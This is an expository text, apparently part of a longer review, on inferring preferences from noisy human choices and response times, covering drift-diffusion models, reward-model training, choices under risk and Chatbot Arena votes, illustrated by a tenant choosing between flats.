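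Wording effects would be a bigger problem than random noise, because averaging over more people doesn't remove them. In PluriHarms, the two versions of the reactor request had average ratings of 80 and 65, a gap that random contradictions are unlikely to produce. However, the higher-rated version mentioned ignoring alarms and rapidly increasing reactivity, so annotators may reasonably have thought it was worse. For the other two pairs of equivalent prompts, the averages differed by about a point or less. In one of these pairs, about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of annotators rated the two versions more than 30 points apart, but their differences almost cancelled out, as we would expect from noise.

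Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items before each repeat. Repeats can show that an answer is unstable, but not why. Also varying the difference in value between the options would help identify the cause. A tenant who wavers at 200 euros because it is the balance point will accept 300 euros 88% of the time. A tenant who has no settled view of the longer commute may keep giving mixed answers at 300 euros, or may answer differently when the landlord rewords the description of the commute.

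## What response times add to the choice

A tenant who accepts a saving of 400 euros at once seems keener than one who accepts it after a long pause, though both give the same answer. People usually decide faster when the options are further apart. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) cites studies that found this when people judged which of two numbers was larger, chose between colours, and weighed money now against money later. This looks odd to an economist, because people spend longest on the choices where they have least to lose. The usual explanation is that a small difference takes longer to discover.

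### Evidence that drifts towards a barrier

The *drift-diffusion model* describes how a single process could produce both the choice and its timing. Roger Ratcliff applied it to memory in 1978, and it is now a standard model of quick decisions in psychology. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, use a simple version with three steps:

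1. The person spends a fixed time taking in the options, called the *non-decision time*.
2. Evidence about which option is better starts at zero and builds up. After τ seconds of deliberation it equals Δτ plus a random term with mean zero and variance τ, so the utility gap Δ is the average speed at which the evidence drifts.
3. The person stops when the evidence first reaches a barrier. They choose the first option if it reaches a, and the second if it reaches −a.

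The height of the barrier, a, represents caution. Someone with a high barrier waits for more evidence, so their choices are slower and more consistent. The model implies that

P(choose the first option) = 1/(1 + e^(−2aΔ)), and

mean decision time = (a/Δ) tanh(aΔ), or a² if Δ is zero.

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with β = 2a. If we code a choice of the first option as +1 and of the second as −1, the mean choice is tanh(aΔ). Dividing it by the mean decision time gives

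Δ/a = mean choice / mean decision time.

A large gap therefore shows up as consistent, fast choices.

For our tenant, let one unit of utility be 200 euros a month and let a be 2. β is then 4 per unit, or 0.02 per euro, as before. Suppose the landlord offers 400 euros ten times and 600 euros ten times, and the tenant accepts every time. The choices alone don't distinguish the two offers, and the best-fitting gap is infinite for both. But the tenant takes an average of 1.9 seconds to accept 400 euros and 1.0 second to accept 600. The mean choice is 1 in both cases, so the estimated gap is 2 divided by the mean time, or about 210 euros for the first offer and 400 for the second. The true gaps are 200 and 400. Estimates from real data would rarely be this close, because the time taken for a single decision about the 400-euro offer has a standard deviation of 1.3 seconds.

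### Why times help most where choices help least

*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (Echenique, Fallah and Jordan, 2025) gives the joint probability of a choice c (+1 or −1) and a decision time t. The part of its logarithm that depends on the gap Δ is acΔ − Δ²t/2. Differentiating this twice with respect to Δ gives −t, so if we know a, the Fisher information about Δ in one timed choice is the mean decision time. If we observe only the choice, the information is 4a²p(1 − p).

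Both equal a² at an exact tie, so timing the answer adds nothing there. A small change in Δ hardly affects the mean time at that point, because the mean time is at its peak. As the gap widens, the information in the choice alone shrinks exponentially, while the mean decision time shrinks only in proportion to 1/Δ. For the tenant, the difference soon becomes large:

| Offer (euros) | Chance of a yes | Mean decision time (seconds) | Standard error of m from 100 choices (euros) | The same with times (euros) |
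|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 50% | 4.0 | 10 | 10 |
| 300 | 88% | 3.0 | 15 | 11 |
| 400 | 98% | 1.9 | 38 | 14 |
| 600 | 99.97% | 1.0 | 270 | 20 |

The 270-euro figure is nominal, since the tenant would probably accept all 100 offers. At 600 euros, one timed answer provides as much information as about 186 untimed ones. An offer near the balance point still provides the most information per answer, but with timing it no longer provides more per second of deliberation, because every second provides the same amount.

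Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing two estimators. They give the example of an online shop whose customers skip nearly every product. The skips alone reveal little about whether a customer mildly dislikes a product or hates it, but the speed of the skips might reveal more.

### Caution and strength of preference

Choices alone reveal only the product βΔ, but Echenique, Fallah and Jordan point out that response times provide a second equation. The choices give aΔ and the ratio of mean choice to mean response time gives Δ/a, so together they determine both Δ and a.

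Two other tenants also have a balance point of 200 euros, and both accept 400 euros 88% of the time. The first takes 0.8 seconds on average to decide, and the second takes 3.0. In the model, the first tenant's evidence drifts as fast as our original tenant's, but the barrier is half as high. The second tenant has the original barrier, but the evidence drifts half as fast. An analyst who saw only their choices would estimate a β of 0.01 for both and could not tell that the first was hasty.

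This only partly separates noise from preference. The model sets the noise in the evidence to one unit. A slow drift could mean that the second tenant cares less about money and time, or that their evidence is noisier and their barrier correspondingly higher. Both explanations predict the same choices and response times.

### A test with tilted bars

Xing analyses an experiment with tilted bars that Tavares and colleagues ran. It provides a check on the link between response time and difficulty because the experimenters set the true gap between the two bars' distances from a target angle. Participants took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. One response time carried 0.035 bits of information about the size of the gap, compared with 0.0001 bits for one choice.

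That is about 350 times as much, but only a tenth of the 0.33 bits that a choice carried about which bar was closer. A single response time is weak evidence, so an analyst would have to combine many of them.

Response times fall roughly as much as the drift-diffusion model predicts. Xing fits a logistic curve to everyone's choices and finds that each step of difference adds 1.14 to the log odds. With that slope, the model predicts that decision times fall by 45% between a tie and a gap of three steps. The observed fall is 36%, which would match if people spent about 0.4 seconds of each trial seeing the bars and pressing a key. This calculation is rough because it treats 25 people with very different slopes as one.

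Xing also examines where people looked. At a given gap, an extra second looking at one bar rather than the other was associated with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it, almost as much as a full step of difference. Looking may have influenced the choice, but people may also have looked longer at the bar they already leaned towards.

### Preferences without a noise distribution

The drift-diffusion model makes strong assumptions about noise. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues ask what response times can reveal about preferences without those assumptions. Suppose a person chooses x over y with probability p above one half. If the noise can have any distribution, x may still have the lower utility. For example, a tenant might like the farther flat slightly more on most days but far less on a few. The tenant would then choose it most of the time, even though its utility is lower on average.

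Let F(x)(t) be the share of the person's choices of x that take no longer than t seconds, and define F(y)(t) in the same way. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that x has at least as much utility as y if

F(y)(t) ≤ p/(1 − p) × F(x)(t) for every t.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p makes the inequality easier to interpret. Whatever deadline we pick, the person must have chosen x before it at least as often as y.

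The proof assumes that people answer faster when the momentary difference in utility is larger, whichever option it favours. The answers given before a deadline are then the ones in which this difference exceeded a certain size. If people choose x more often than y before every deadline, differences above any given size favour x at least as often as y. Adding these up over all sizes shows that the average difference also favours x or is zero. Since the noise averages zero, the average difference equals the utility gap, so x has at least as much utility as y.

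The condition also works for groups. In the earlier example, 70% of tenants prefer the farther flat by 50 euros and 30% prefer the nearer one by 500, so the majority choice is worse on average. If stronger preferences produce faster answers, the first answers will favour the nearer flat. The condition then fails, so the analyst draws no conclusion and avoids wrongly inferring that the farther flat is better on average.

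The condition is easier to meet as p rises. Near an even split, choices of y must be slower than choices of x throughout the distribution. If p is 0.9, the condition can fail only before the fastest ninth of the x choices have been made. It always holds for the better option under symmetric noise, which includes the logistic and normal models, and under the drift-diffusion model. An analyst who accepts one of those models therefore loses nothing by using the weaker assumption to identify the better option.

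If the noise is symmetric, an analyst can also use response times to infer preferences between options that the person has never compared. Suppose someone usually chooses z over both x and y, but does so slowly against x and quickly against y. Then z is presumably closer in value to x than to y, which makes x better than y. Because response times vary, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues compare the time by which a share (1 − p)/p of the choices of z have been made, where p is the probability of choosing z in that pair. If z beats x 80% of the time and y 60% of the time, the analyst should compare the 25th percentile of the first set of times with the 67th percentile of the second. Comparing means or medians can give the wrong order. If the noise also has the same distribution for every pair, the analyst can predict how often the person would choose x over y.

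In the journal version, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021) report that applying these tools produced "remarkable prediction accuracy", but the results depend on response times being comparable. Without the assumption about the noise, it also matters more whether people do answer faster when the difference in utility is larger, as the tools assume.

### From a ratio to a reward model

Li and colleagues turn the identity for Δ/a into a practical estimator. For each question, they divide the average choice by the average decision time, then run an ordinary linear regression of these ratios on the differences between the options' features. This gives the weights divided by a, which is enough to rank the options. They added the estimator to an algorithm that looks for a person's favourite option within a fixed amount of time. In simulations based on three real datasets, the algorithm made significantly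 fewer mistakes when it used decision times than when it didn't.

The method needs repeated answers to each question, and datasets for training AI systems often contain each comparison only once. The analyst must then predict the mean decision time from the features of the options, and errors in that prediction distort the estimated rewards. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, propose a loss function that limits the damage. For each comparison it is

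(c − (T − t)r₀ − rt)²,

where c is the choice, T is the observed decision time, t is the predicted mean time, r₀ is a rough first estimate of the reward gap, and r is the estimate being fitted. If t is slightly too high, the second term rises by the error times r₀ and the third falls by the error times r. When r₀ and r are both close to the truth, these changes almost cancel. Statisticians call this property *Neyman orthogonality*.

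For linear rewards, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the variance of the usual choice-only estimate grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the variance of an estimate that also uses response times grows far more slowly. They also tested the method on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of about 500,000 comparisons of AI-generated images. They simulated both the choices and the response times with the drift-diffusion model, treating an existing reward model as the truth. The method beat training on choices alone, which shows that it works if people behave as the drift-diffusion model assumes, but not whether they do.

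Echenique, Fallah and Jordan's method is more general. It requires only a formula for the ratio of mean choice to mean time, so it also covers models in which evidence for each option builds up separately, and models in which people start each decision already leaning one way or the other. Such leanings matter because people's errors in difficult tasks are often faster than their correct answers, while in the basic drift-diffusion model both take equally long.

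One study used response times to help model real decisions by 100 people, each of whom chose about 141 times between some money now and ten dollars later. A separate model for each person, trained on their first 100 choices, predicted the rest with an error rate of 6.3% when it included response times and 7.5% when it didn't. Including the times also made almost 90% of people appear more patient. If those estimates are right, choice data alone slightly understate how much people value later rewards.

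The improvement is modest, but it comes from people's actual response times. The model overstated how much those times varied. About 95% of them fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean, which Echenique, Fallah and Jordan count as a success. If the drift-diffusion model were correct, however, the figure would be about 83% at a tie and lower for clearer choices.

### Ranking answers by speed

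*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses response times without modelling them. It sorts each annotator's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the reward model to give the faster ones larger reward gaps. The method assumes only that, within a group of similar comparisons, stronger preferences tend to produce faster answers. It doesn't matter if one annotator is twice as fast as another, and an extremely slow answer has no more effect than any other answer in last place. If a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to the Bradley–Terry model.

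In simulations, including some in which annotators worked at different speeds, ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model's performance with 61–83% as much data. Kaufmann and colleagues then tried it on real response times from MultiPref, in which 227 crowdworkers compared chatbot responses, and found that ranking by those times didn't help.

The method worked when Kaufmann and colleagues ranked comparisons by how far four annotators agreed, raising the reward model's score on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, by 3.0 percentage points. Ranking by whether annotators called their preference slight or clear raised it by 0.6 points, which could be chance. They suspect the response times were uninformative because annotators also had to rate several qualities of the responses and justify their answers. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes to use the timestamps that annotation platforms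 already collect, though a simpler task might produce more useful ones.

### Many annotators with different tastes

Times might also help to recover the average preference of a group whose members disagree, but applying Li and colleagues' ratio to their pooled answers would not work. Suppose all the tenants in the 70–30 example have a barrier of 2. Those who prefer the farther flat take 3.7 seconds on average, and those who prefer the nearer one take 0.8. Dividing the overall mean choice by the overall mean time puts the farther flat ahead by 3 euros, which is no better than the 2 euros estimated from choices alone. The true average puts the nearer flat ahead by 115 euros.

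*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) solves this by scoring each answer before averaging. Each choice counts as plus or minus a weight that depends on how long it took. The paper derives the only smooth formula for which a person's average score equals their utility gap, however large the gap is. With a barrier of 2, a choice made in half a second gets a weight of 3.5 units, or 700 euros, and a choice made in four seconds gets about 16 euros. Averaged over enough tenants, the scores come to −115 euros. The method works even if each person answers only once and the analyst doesn't know who gave which answer.

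The formula requires the height of the barrier, which Echenique and colleagues estimate from the fastest answers. Evidence can rarely move far in a very short time, even when it drifts quickly, so the scarcity of very fast answers indicates how high the barrier is.

They tested the method on 13,793 choices from 98 people in the same experiment on money now or later. They aimed to recover the average of the individual weights on money and delay from anonymous samples. With 5,000 choices, the estimated weights pointed about 4° away from that average, compared with 6° or 7° for the Bradley–Terry model. Response times helped, but there was little error to remove, perhaps because the options differed in only two features. In simulations, the error of their method kept falling as the data grew, while the error of the choice-only method stopped shrinking.

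Another way to handle varied tastes is to adapt to each new person. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) gives a language model a few examples of someone's choices and asks it to predict the next one. Sun, Xu and Wei tried this with GPT-2 on data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, knowing they would receive one food from the chosen pair at random. With 16 examples, adding response times raised accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5% for people unlike those in the training data, and from 67.5% to 71.0% for people like them.

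Adding response times raised GPT-2's accuracy on simulated data from 69.4% to 87.5% for unfamiliar people, but lowered it from 92.5% to 90.5% for familiar ones. Under the Bradley–Terry model that Sun, Xu and Wei assume, ordinary logistic regression would recover a new person's weights from enough varied choices, so their claim that adaptation from choices alone is "fundamentally impossible" is too strong. Their proof concerns a simplified model that converts a summary of the choices into weights in one linear step.

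### Other reasons for a slow answer

The time an analyst records includes non-decision time, such as time spent reading. Ignoring even a little of it distorts the estimated gaps, especially large ones. If our tenant spends half a second reading each offer and the analyst counts it as deliberation, the estimated gap falls from 100 to 86 euros at the 300-euro offer, but from 400 to 267 at the 600-euro offer. Li and colleagues assume that the non-decision time is the same for every question, and find that not knowing it makes little difference in their simulations. The assumption is plausible for pictures of snacks. With two long chatbot responses, reading may take most of the recorded time, and reading time may vary with the length of the responses. Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Kaufmann and colleagues grouped the MultiPref comparisons by length as well as by annotator, and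 response times still didn't help.

Distraction can distort the estimate more. If the tenant takes a five-minute phone call during one of 100 answers to the 600-euro offer, the mean time rises from one second to four, and the estimated gap falls from 400 euros to 100. An analyst can limit this effect by capping long times or using only their order. Very fast answers are harder to deal with, because someone who clicks without reading looks like someone with a strong preference. Under the weights that Echenique and colleagues derive, a half-second click counts about 45 times as much as a choice made in four seconds. Random clicks would eventually cancel out, but clicks that always favour the response on the left would do so only if the order of the responses was random.

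Differences in caution cause a similar problem. If an analyst assumes that everyone has the same barrier, hasty people seem to have stronger preferences than careful ones. The analyst can avoid this by comparing each answer only with others from the same annotator, provided that the annotator doesn't become hastier during the session. This isn't possible with anonymous data, and Echenique and colleagues list the assumption of a shared barrier as a limitation of their method.

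People also slow down when options are hard to compare, as Shubatt and Yang found, and this is the most serious difficulty for interpreting an even split. In the drift-diffusion model, a hard comparison would slow the drift, just as a small gap in value does. If the barrier is still 2, the earlier tenant, who picks the better flat only 60% of the time although it is better by 200 euros, takes 3.9 seconds on average. A tenant choosing between two otherwise similar flats that differ by 20 euros in value also picks the better one 60% of the time and takes the same average time.

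Xing argues that an analyst needs response times to distinguish a near-tie from a large difference that the person failed to resolve. The experiment with tilted bars can't establish this. A larger gap always made the comparison easier, so the experiment included no large differences that were hard to see.

Response times can, however, help identify an even split caused by lack of effort. At a tie, the mean decision time is a², so a careful person takes a long time to choose between equally good options. If annotators split evenly after a second or two on responses that take a minute to read, they probably haven't compared them properly. If they split evenly after long deliberation, the responses may be equally good or just hard to compare, and the analyst needs evidence from other comparisons to tell which.

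## What is inferred when the assumed noise is wrong

To turn choices into a utility gap, an analyst has to assume something about the noise. The simplest mistake is to use the wrong β. Suppose the landlord sees how often the tenant accepts an offer of x, and calculates the balance point with an assumed value b in place of the true β. The log odds are β(x − m), and the landlord divides them by b, so the inferred balance point is

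x − (β/b)(x − m).

Our tenant has a balance point of 200 euros and a β of 0.02. From many answers at a single price, the landlord would infer the following balance points:

| Offer (euros) | Assuming β = 0.01 | Assuming β = 0.02 | Assuming β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 250 | 150 | 200 | 225 |
| 300 | 100 | 200 | 250 |
| 400 | 0 | 200 | 300 |

At an even split the log odds are zero, so dividing them by any b gives zero. Away from an even split, the error grows in proportion to the distance between the offer and the balance point. A correct noise model therefore matters far more for interpreting confident choices than balanced ones. A landlord who assumes that b is 0.005 even concludes from answers at 400 euros that the tenant would pay an extra 400 euros a month for the longer commute.

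Including some balanced offers reduces the error. If half the answers are at 200 euros and half at 400, the best-fitting balance point is about 170 when the landlord assumes 0.01 and 202 when he or she assumes 0.04. If the offers are spread evenly on both sides of the balance point, the errors cancel.

In a reward model, which has no outside unit such as euros, a wrong but constant β multiplies every reward by the same number. This leaves the ranking of the responses unchanged, but it changes the size of each reward relative to the penalty for departing from the original language model.

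Psychophysicists run the same risk when a test is too short to measure the slope of a person's curve. *Efficient estimation of stereo thresholds* (Serrano-Pedraza, Vancleef and colleagues, 2020) examines a test of depth perception in which people wearing 3D glasses pick out the part of a screen that appears at a different depth. Slopes varied widely. On average, accuracy rose from near chance to near its maximum as the difference in depth grew ten- to twentyfold, but for at least one person this took more than a thousandfold increase. In simulated tests of 30 trials, assuming the wrong slope biased the estimated threshold, and assuming too steep a curve generally did more harm than assuming one that was too shallow. The researchers recommend assuming a curve shallower than those of 60–80% of people. In their simulations, this generally worked better than five methods that estimated the slope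 or averaged over its possible values.

The advice can differ from the table, where a β that is too low does more damage than one that is too high, because an adaptive test keeps its questions close to the threshold. There is little distance there for a low β to exaggerate. Too high a β makes the analyst overreact to slips, which probably explains the asymmetry. If the tenant happens to refuse 300 euros, that refusal favours a balance point of 300 over one of 200 by about 4 to 1 when β is 0.02, but by 28 to 1 when the landlord assumes 0.04.

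Testing an estimate with new questions can catch such errors. *A novel bias-free approach for robust perceptual threshold estimation* tested four methods for finding the contrast at which people answer correctly 70% of the time. When people were tested again at the estimated contrasts, they were right 84–85% of the time under three of the methods and 71% under the fourth. Similarly, a landlord who had wrongly put the balance point at 300 euros could offer 300 again and see the tenant accept 88% of the time instead of the expected 50%.

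### A leaning that passes for value

People may also lean towards an option for reasons unrelated to its value, such as its place on the page. If the leaning adds a constant η to the log odds, they become

η + β(x − m) = β(x − (m − η/β)).

The landlord now infers a balance point of m − η/β. If the tenant leans towards the farther flat with η = 1, the landlord infers 150 euros instead of 200. Balanced choices no longer prevent this error, because the tenant's choices now split evenly at 150. Offering more prices does not help either, since a tenant with a balance point of 150 and no leaning would respond to every offer just as this tenant does.

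If the leaning comes from position, the landlord can expose it by swapping the order of the flats. The inferred balance point would be 150 euros with the farther flat first and 250 with it second, and their average, 200 euros, is correct. A leaning caused by something attached to one flat, such as a flattering photograph, stays with that flat when the order changes, so swapping does not expose it.

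Xing motivates log odds of this form with *rational inattention*, an economic theory in which people weigh the benefit of learning more about their options against the effort it takes. A person starts with some tendency to choose one option and gathers information that might overturn it. The more effort this takes, the lower β is. The starting tendency is a separate term, so it doesn't shrink along with β and matters more when people are less attentive. If the tenant's β were 0.01, the same leaning would shift the inferred balance point by 100 euros instead of 50.

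A reward model can fit people's choices perfectly even when those choices are biased, so a good fit is no evidence that the rewards are free of the bias. Suppose response A is better than response B by 0.5 in log odds, but B has a more familiar format, which adds 1 to the log odds in its favour. People then choose B 62% of the time. If every response has its own fixed bonus for format, the Bradley–Terry model fits the choices perfectly, with each reward equal to the response's value plus its bonus.

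Whether a bonus counts as an error depends on what the developer wants to measure. Xing's target is the judgment a person would make after taking in everything relevant. Even then, someone might prefer the familiar format because it is easier to use. In that case, part of the bonus belongs in the reward.

### Gambles that shrink together

Noise can also mislead researchers who compare choices across tasks. If the utility gaps between options are smaller in one task than in another, people will seem less decided in that task even if their preferences and the size of the noise are the same. Economists disagree about how much this explains a well-known anomaly in choices under risk.

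Suppose someone chooses between a certain 16 euros and an 80% chance of 21 euros, and then between a 25% chance of 16 euros and a 20% chance of 21 euros. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning divided by four. Under *expected utility theory*, people multiply the utility of each prize by its probability, so this shrinks the utility gap to a quarter of its size but can't reverse it. Anyone who prefers the certain 16 euros should therefore also prefer the 25% chance of 16 euros. In a similar experiment that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, 80% of people took the certain money, but 65% took the riskier gamble in the scaled-down pair. Economists call this pattern the *common ratio effect*.

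*Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (Echenique and Tserenjigmid, 2026) explains that noise alone can produce a weaker version of the common ratio effect. Dividing both options' chances of winning by four makes the gap in expected utility between them a quarter as large. If the noise is the same size in both pairs, choices in the second pair are then closer to an even split. With logistic noise, someone who takes the certain money 80% of the time in the first pair would take the 25% chance of that money only 59% of the time in the second.

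The result depends on where the noise enters. If a person's utility for each sum of money fluctuates, scaling down the gambles shrinks the noise and the utility gap between the options by the same factor, so the person picks the safer option 80% of the time in both pairs. Echenique and Tserenjigmid favour this model, partly because it implies that people never pick a plainly worse gamble. People occasionally do, so this argument supports the model more as an interpretation of expected utility theory than as a description of how people choose.

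Constant noise can at most halve anyone's chance of picking the safer option, because it moves each person's probability towards one half without crossing it. If 80% take the certain money, at least 40% should take the 25% chance, however much tastes differ. Kahneman and Tversky's figure was 35%, slightly below that minimum.

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid the problem by asking 900 people for valuations. In our example, a person would state what certain sum is as good as an 80% chance of 21 euros, and then what sum at a 25% chance is as good as a 20% chance of 21 euros. Under expected utility theory, the two sums should be equal. Noise scatters the answers, but if it pushes them up as often as down, neither sum should be systematically higher. McGranaghan and colleagues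 found no systematic difference. They also gave the same people ordinary choices, and showed that noise could create the common ratio effect there even for people whose valuations showed no common ratio preference.

Interpreting valuations also requires assumptions about noise. Suppose utility is the square root of the amount, and the person's judgment of the utility gap is off by 0.2, equally often in either direction. In the scaled-down pair, this error counts four times as much. The average stated sum would be 13.5 euros for the original pair and 14.1 for the scaled-down one, a difference that looks like a common ratio effect. This bias can't explain why McGranaghan and colleagues found no such effect. But Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that, with other symmetric errors and enough curvature in utility, the two averages could take almost any values. Counting how often one sum exceeds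 the other avoids the problem of curvature, but the count depends on how a person's two errors are correlated.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer to look for cases where the majority switches between the safer and the riskier option. In 41% of 143 earlier experiments, most people chose the safer option in the original pair and the riskier one in the scaled-down pair, and in 7% they did the reverse. In McGranaghan and colleagues' experiments, each pattern appeared 10% of the time.

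This test is more demanding than looking for any drop in the share, but a pooled majority can switch even when no individual's preference does. Suppose 70% of people prefer the certain money and take it 95% of the time, while the other 30% prefer the gamble so strongly that they almost always take it. People then choose the certain money about two-thirds of the time overall. Dividing everyone's log odds by four lowers the safer option's share to 47%. The proofs that the test is unbiased don't cover this case, because where they allow noise of a constant size, they also assume that errors are symmetric around a shared utility.

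Repeated choices by the same person avoid the pooling problem. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues had 115 students make each choice 11 times and recorded how long they took. They then applied the earlier condition on choices before every deadline, which can reveal a preference without assuming a specific noise distribution. This revealed about 89% of the preferences. In three sets of gambles, among the students whose preferences were revealed in both pairs, 9–14% preferred the riskier option to certain money, and 52–65% preferred the riskier option in the scaled-down pair.

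This is the best evidence that noise isn't the whole explanation, although it assumes that people answer faster when they feel more strongly. It is also compatible with McGranaghan and colleagues' result, because the effect may exist for some gambles and not others. Most earlier experiments used guaranteed amounts worth 75–100% of the gamble's average payout. Echenique and Tserenjigmid simulated a person with a genuine common ratio preference, whose choices reversed in only 383 of 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. In *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026) mapped preferences over many such combinations and found patterns that no leading theory predicts.

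The same problem affects the broader claim that people have no stable preferences, which is based on their appearing more cautious when choosing than when naming a price. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, point out that the two methods needn't give the same figures even if preferences are stable. Someone might choose the safer option 88% of the time but state prices that favour it only 70% of the time, because pricing is noisier. Even under their strictest assumptions, they could reject stable preferences in only 20% of 323 earlier experiments and 12% of 424 experiments from McGranaghan and colleagues' two studies.

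That isn't strong support for stable preferences, because the test has little power. When O'Donoghue and colleagues linked each person's choices to their valuations, and assumed normal distributions for tastes and noise, they rejected stable preferences in about 80% of 84 datasets. People appeared more cautious in their choices than in their valuations in roughly half of the datasets, and less cautious in the rest. Any of these rejections could also be due to a wrong assumption about the noise.

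### Hard because close, hard because hidden

Xing's model lets β differ between pairs as well as between tasks. A comparison can be hard because the options are close in value, or because the important difference between them is hidden. For example, one chatbot response may be fluent but subtly misleading, and a person who doesn't notice will choose between it and an accurate response almost at random. Similarly, the tenant picks a flat only 60% of the time although it is better by 200 euros a month. Apart from the leaning η, Xing's model is the weak utility model, which sets no limit on difficulty.

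If β varies in this way, there may be no set of utilities that fits the choices. Xing shows that the Bradley–Terry model can fit them exactly only if the log odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons. In the earlier example of three flats, the model required people to choose A over C 96% of the time. If they do so only 84% of the time, the log odds around the loop add up to 1.6, and no utilities will fit exactly.

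Developers fit the model anyway, and the result can be worse than imprecise. Xing gives an example in which A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. Think of A as a flat whose advantages are hard to see, such as thick walls, and of B as one that is visibly nicer than C. At one of the noise levels Xing considers, the choices and the fit are:

| Pair | True gap | β | Actual choices for the better option | Fitted choices for the better option |
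|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The majority is right about every pair, yet the fitted model ranks B above A. With 100 comparisons of each pair, B wins 128 times in total and A wins 120, because B's advantage over C is so easy to see. More answers in the same proportions would only make the analyst surer of the wrong ranking. Asking about A and B five times as often as about the other pairs would put A first, even though nobody's preferences or attention had changed.

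Following the majorities would also give the right order here, but not the sizes of the gaps. Xing proves that, without leanings, any utilities that agree with the majority in every pair can fit the data perfectly, given a suitable β for each pair, so A could be worth 2 or 200. If leanings can also vary freely between pairs, even the order can't be recovered, because any utilities will fit. A larger reward model or more answers to the same questions can't narrow the possibilities.

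This result applies when β and η are unrestricted. With a plausible restriction, an analyst can still infer a lot about preferences. For example, Shubatt and Yang calculate the difficulty of a comparison from its gains and losses, which allows far fewer competing explanations. But the analyst needs evidence for the restriction from outside the choices being fitted, such as Shubatt and Yang's experiment with phone plans of known cost.

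β can also differ between pairs because different people judged them. Xing found a sixfold range of slopes in the tilted-bar experiment, so if careful annotators happen to label some pairs and careless ones label others, the pairs will appear to differ in difficulty.

### A test on votes about chatbots

Xing looked for loops that don't add up in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the responses of two language models. The data contain 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the votes, and kept only pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes. That left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models.

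Xing then split the log odds into a part that a single score for each model can reproduce and a *cyclic* part that it can't. The cyclic part was 4.2% of the total, measured in squared log odds and weighted by votes. Some of that is chance, since a finite sample of votes would show a cyclic part even if voters followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. In 2,000 simulations of such voters, the cyclic part averaged 2.5% of the total and was rarely as large as in the real data (p = 0.008).

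The result held when Xing required at least 50 votes per pair (p = 0.046) or at least 200 (p = 0.008). It weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half a win for each model, and disappeared when the analysis also included pairs with few votes. No single loop of three models stood out, so the evidence comes from the overall excess.

The votes therefore probably don't fit a single score for each model, but the misfit is small. After a rough correction for chance, Xing estimates that the best set of scores loses about 0.0013 bits of information per vote, which is equivalent to being off by about two percentage points on a win rate near 50%.

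The test also can't show whether limited attention is the cause. The votes come from many people and cover many kinds of prompt. If one model is better at programming and another at poetry, or if voters have different tastes, loops can fail to add up even when everyone examines the responses carefully. The website also chose which models to pair. Xing accepts these limits and describes the result as consistent with the attention model but not unique evidence for it. An example like the three flats still shows only what could go wrong, not how often it does.

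### Estimating the noise as well

Instead of assuming a value for β, an analyst can let it depend on things likely to affect it. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) does this for reward models. The probability that an annotator prefers one response is σ(s(x)Δ), where Δ is the reward gap and s(x) is a noise scale that replaces β and depends on facts about the annotator, such as age or education. s(x) can be negative for someone who tends to choose the worse response.

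As with β and Δ, the choices reveal only the product of s(x) and Δ. Liu, Lu and Sun therefore fix part of the scale in advance and estimate the rest as a weighted sum of the annotator's characteristics. The fixed part must be one that no such weighted sum can equal, or s(x) and Δ could still trade off against each other. Liu, Lu and Sun also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features of the response. The best reward weights are easy to find if the scale is known, and vice versa, but finding both together is harder. Their algorithm alternates between the two, and it is guaranteed to converge to the true values only if it starts close enough to them.

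The method also produces confidence intervals for the rewards. When a system picks the best of several responses, Liu, Lu and Sun suggest choosing the one with the highest lower bound instead of the highest estimate. But the intervals account only for sampling error, assuming the model is correct. If the scale depends on something the model omits, a narrow interval can be centered on the wrong value.

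Their application lets noise vary with the annotator but not with the pair of responses. It can reduce the influence of careless annotators, but if a flaw is hard for everyone to see, the two responses will still get nearly equal fitted rewards. Like other methods that estimate reliability from shared items, it also assumes that all annotators have the same underlying rewards.

To estimate noise that varies between pairs, an analyst needs something that changes the difficulty without changing the value, or changes the value by a known amount. A price change can do the latter. Suppose the tenant picks the farther of two flats 60% of the time, and the landlord cuts its rent by another 100 euros. If the flats were close in value and β is 0.02, the tenant will now pick the farther one 92% of the time. If the farther flat was already better by 200 euros but the two were hard to compare, the figure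 will rise only to 65%. This calculation assumes that the rent cut doesn't itself make the flats easier to compare, which Shubatt and Yang's results call into question.

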